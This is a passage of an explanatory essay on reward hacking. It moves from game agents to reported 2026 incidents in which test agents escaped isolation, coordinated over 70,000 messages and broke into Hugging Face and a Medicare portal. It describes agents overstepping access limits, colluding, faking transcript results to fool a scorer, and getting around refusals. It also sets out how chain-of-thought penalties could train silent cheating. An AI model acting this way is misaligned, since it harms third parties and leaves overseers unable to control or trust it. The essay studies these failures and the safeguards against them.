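If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the limit for a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, and for 100 million decisions it is 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can destroy something worth more than everything else the system produces, the limit is too high to be useful. Christiano notes that the mathematical guarantee behind the limit holds only for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

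No decision in CoastRunners could do harm outside the game, so ρ was effectively zero. However, the argument holds only if the system retrains on a good objective, and OpenAI's agent did not have one. More training on the same score would only have made the boat better at circling. The designers had to notice the problem and change the reward themselves, and the closed world gave them time to do so.

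Engineers can sometimes create similar conditions with real machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests letting a small drone explore freely while it is high above the ground, where a person or a trusted program has time to rescue it. But Christiano warns that even when stakes are low, a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps, each of which people fail to understand.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their cases that a system will leave its sandbox whenever that is a way to reach its goal. As a prediction, this is too strong. Half of Layzell's runs produced real oscillators even though radio signals were available, and only one of the Freiburg team's three Q\*bert runs ended with a policy that used the blinking bug. A search can find an exploit only if it happens to try it, and it keeps the exploit only if it scores higher than the alternatives found so far.

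Designers can't know in advance what a search will try. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that manages road traffic. Its designers might assume, without realising it, that the traffic-routing equipment has no bugs or security holes.

The case for crude scores therefore depends on knowing what an agent can affect and what can affect its score. For CoastRunners, both lists were short, and everything on them was easy to replace. Such lists are easy to get wrong even for a board game, since few people in 1997 would have thought to include the other player's computer memory.

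## What changes when the agent acts on real software

A robot trained in a simulator has to leave it before it can do anything useful, and many exploits stop working at that point. An agent that handles email or writes code trains and works on the same kind of computer. Nathan Lambert made this point in the Interconnects essay on over-optimisation, writing that in robotics the difference between simulator and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour, and that physical bodies respond far more slowly than electronics. Digital work has neither protection. Lambert described it as "sim=real" and considered exploits there "possible and expected".

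Lambert didn't say what this means for a particular exploit, but it implies that if an agent learns in training to get round a check in some piece of software, the same commands will get round it wherever someone runs that software with the same settings. The software used in training still won't perfectly match the software in use elsewhere, because engineers fix faults and companies often run their products with different settings from their experiments.

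The agents that act on real software are mostly language models. Dharna and colleagues describe how developers train such a model on huge amounts of internet text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to a computer. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or uses up its budget. Along the way, the model usually writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought.

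An Atari agent had 18 actions to choose from. An agent that started by typing at random on an ordinary keyboard would almost never produce a working command, because nearly all of the about 4 × 10³⁹ possible 20-character lines do nothing. A language model has a better starting point because its training text contained vast numbers of commands and explanations of what they do. Dharna and colleagues argue that such abilities can "supercharge" the failures already seen in games.

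### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the agents.

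The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet and then the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by ExploitGym agents. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks out an internal service, and investigators find that someone has gained administrator control of it. |
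| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
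| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reported that the agents took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, nearly five a minute, and that credentials on four other platforms were compromised.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. But the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the matter to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the investigators used an open-weight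 model on their own computers.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95 percent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

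The researchers took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

### The five conditions on real computers

The CoastRunners boat was harmless because all its actions were moves in the game, a reset erased their effects, its score controlled nothing outside the game, its trick was useless elsewhere, and people could inspect it before anyone used it. None of these conditions fully held in July 2026.

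Unlike a move inside a simulation, a command can affect anything that the computer can reach. But a computer with no connections is of little use for many tasks. OpenAI's researchers wanted their agents to install software and sometimes read web pages, so they allowed limited connections and tried to control them.

Resets also worked badly. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the compromised internal service with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages agents had been leaving there for one another, but by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier messages existed. Replacing the software didn't change the agents' policy. Material left by earlier agents also outlasted their runs, and on 19 July agents from a different model used it to regain administrator access. Resetting OpenAI's systems could not restore anything at Hugging Face.

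The score mattered more than a score in CoastRunners because OpenAI uses results like these to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Cheating would make a model look better at exploiting vulnerabilities than it is, although breaking into another company to improve a score also takes considerable ability.

Skill at finding weaknesses in software is useful almost anywhere, unlike the boat's trick. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models can exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards are insufficient.

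ExploitGym was part of OpenAI's inspection of the research model, and the damage happened during that inspection. Nobody planned to release the model, and no customer ever used it, so in that sense OpenAI did inspect it first.

### Habits that training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had earned reward for getting around the limits of their tasks. That part of its explanation would apply equally well to a game-playing agent.

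In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a fault that gave it access to the library, copied the code and received the reward. In another task, a post on a practice social media site had to show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. Like the Lego arm, both agents met the condition that the reward measured, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

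Some of the training tasks were broken. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note in a shared internal service, asking others to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. The missing internet access and the missing file are what the first section calls wrapper faults, because the code around the agent failed to supply what the task required.

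OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased over the one run it plotted. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging began when agents generalised from training with an official collaboration tool. Together with cases in which agents were rewarded for probing, these trends make reward the most likely cause of the increases, though they don't prove it.

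The Q\*bert agent learned a sequence of hops that was useful in one game, while OpenAI's agents learned a broader habit of exploring their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or didn't work. This habit could carry over from a spreadsheet task to a security test. It is also hard to train away without losing useful behavior, because people often want an agent to find a workaround. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden shortcuts can be desirable and that this makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

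### Tasks that no model had solved

Some ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

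Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in. Fortune (2026) called the combination of a powerful agent, a lot of time and money, and an impossible task a "recipe for disaster". Time matters because the risk accumulates. Suppose a stuck agent has a 1 percent chance per hour of trying something forbidden. The chance that it will have done so within three days is about 50 percent.

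Game-playing agents found bugs over a great many short training episodes. A language-model agent can spend days looking for one within a single episode, reading error messages and changing its approach without any update to its weights. Developers therefore can't rely on a suspicious rise in reward during training to warn them of an exploit.

OpenAI's figures don't fully separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of time spent on it, since agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve. Running the same agents without the 198 impossible tasks would show how much those tasks contributed to the behaviour. If it nearly disappeared, better test design would be an easy and effective fix, but not a complete one, because people also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

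### A check that did not exist

OpenAI's report describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, and The Decoder gives the same motive. Wijk and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full assessment that the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours. They hesitated to use it because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

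OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. Wijk and colleagues believe an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the flag.

The two accounts of the motive are partly compatible, because Greenblatt lists the search for particular solutions among the agents' lesser reasons. The outside researchers' account is more specific and rests on about 1,300 transcripts, but it relies on what agents wrote about their own reasons, and the researchers used other AI models to do most of the reading.

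If they are right, this was an unusual kind of reward hacking. The boat circled because circling earned points, but attacking Hugging Face could not have earned an agent anything it didn't already have. The agents used their general knowledge to form a theory about what produced their score, and they acted on it although it was wrong. An Atari agent can't make this mistake because it has no theory of how it is scored.

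The missing check may also explain why models produced correct flags for more tasks than ExploitGym's own estimate allows. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its 898 targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The low end of that range is about 269 tasks, but only 198 had no correct flag from any model. The estimate may be too high. If it isn't, models got the flags for at least 71 tasks in some other way.

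Unlike the simple learners in the first section, which can't tell a bug from a rule, these agents had been told the rule. They were instructed to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents discussed this restriction at length, and some joined the attack on Hugging Face even after writing that it was outside the scope of their task.

Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs, risking failure at their tasks, to learn about the scorer for the other agents. An agent concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do this. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain why agents followed requests from other agents, but the outside researchers did not investigate this. Training on reward shapes an agent's habits, but those habits do not necessarily maximise reward in every run.

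### Agents that shared what they found

The 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Over 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

Sharing makes a rare discovery much more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular weakness. If 1,200 agents work separately, two or three of them will probably find it. If they share everything, there is a

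1 − (499/500)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

chance that all 1,200 will have it. Something like this happened at Hugging Face. A single agent found the first way to extract data on the morning of 11 July, and hundreds of others had joined the attack by that afternoon.

Discoveries also spread in the Freiburg search, but only through another round of training, and the researchers controlled when that happened. The agents acting on real software could share discoveries in plain text while they were running.

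OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 20,000, about 6 percent exchanged messages and 3.5 percent attacked Hugging Face. Those rates come from a hacking test with many impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary coding work. They do show that the results can be serious even when most agents don't misbehave.

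### What production settings change

OpenAI's main reply is that its customers don't use models this way. Its products instruct the model to stay within bounds and include other controls that the research runs lacked. After the incident, the company built a test that measures how often agents try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

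This is encouraging, and it means that digital work also has a gap between experiments and real use, which in this case makes real use safer. But "can fall" describes results under favourable settings, and OpenAI designed its own test after it knew what to look for. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, 7 would still remain. Those 7 might never have found one another, or one of them might still have discovered the way in.

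The reply also doesn't cover the setting where the damage occurred. Companies test models without some safeguards to find out what the models can do, so they will keep running capable agents this way. OpenAI has therefore also changed its research systems. It now requires stronger isolation for risky work, with several independent barriers, and is building tools to stop a whole class of tests quickly.

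OpenAI's products also include a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. This reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on records from the incident. That is a fair test of whether the reviewer recognises such actions, but it doesn't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked, and these agents rarely gave up.

### Reading millions of words

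The evidence in the Hugging Face case was mostly text, and far too much for people to read, so nobody could spot the problem by watching a short video. The outside researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). At an average of 2 million tokens, the transcripts would come to about 2 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them.

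Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI models do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They warn that the models had much worse judgement than human researchers. One model missed a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time.

Unlike an Atari replay, the transcripts were also not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, agents had tampered with the record to show a false result for a command. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler tampering.

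OpenAI and the outside researchers agree that the agents aimed this deception almost entirely at the automatic scorer rather than at people. The agents were also very open about it in their written reasoning. OpenAI now plans to have monitors read that reasoning wherever a model has access to tools. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

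By 27 June, responders had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and seen that agents were exchanging messages, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still did not understand the significance of the messages after the outage in early July. The company now expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

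Monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they are doing, and training can teach them to stop. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, an agent can get it only by cheating, and the developer subtracts half a point whenever the written reasoning mentions cheating. An agent that gives up scores 0, one that cheats openly scores 0.5, and one that cheats without mentioning it scores 1. The update rule from the first section would therefore favour silent cheating. The penalty is another faulty proxy, because it depends on whether the agent mentions cheating rather than whether it cheats.

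### The Medicare portal

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. An earlier case suggests that not all of these conditions are necessary. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while looking up information about medical spending for an internal test.

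Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

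The agent's aim was reasonable, but it seems to have treated a refusal as one more obstacle. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it found a way round the portal's blocks and would not take no for an answer. A game agent that runs into a wall also tries another direction, which is usually what its designers want. On someone else's computer, a block can mean that the owner has refused permission, and an agent that looks only for a route to the answer will try to get around it as it would a wall in a game.

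OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention it, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

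The government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

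OpenAI could take its time analyzing the CoastRunners boat. After the Medicare breach, each day spent on analysis left the portal's owner unaware of a weakness in its system.

### Other companies and a German wiki

OpenAI's disclosures are the most detailed, but other developers have had similar problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had described models that left their test environments to cheat. Some broke into other companies' networks, with tricks such as impersonating people. According to Mynavi News, Google admitted in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests by outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

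These reports establish that the problem isn't confined to one company's training methods. But we can't use them to tell which company has the worst problem, because the number of reported incidents also depends on how carefully each developer searches its records and whether it publishes what it finds.

OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts to a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how independent researchers found the posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. The company then promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.
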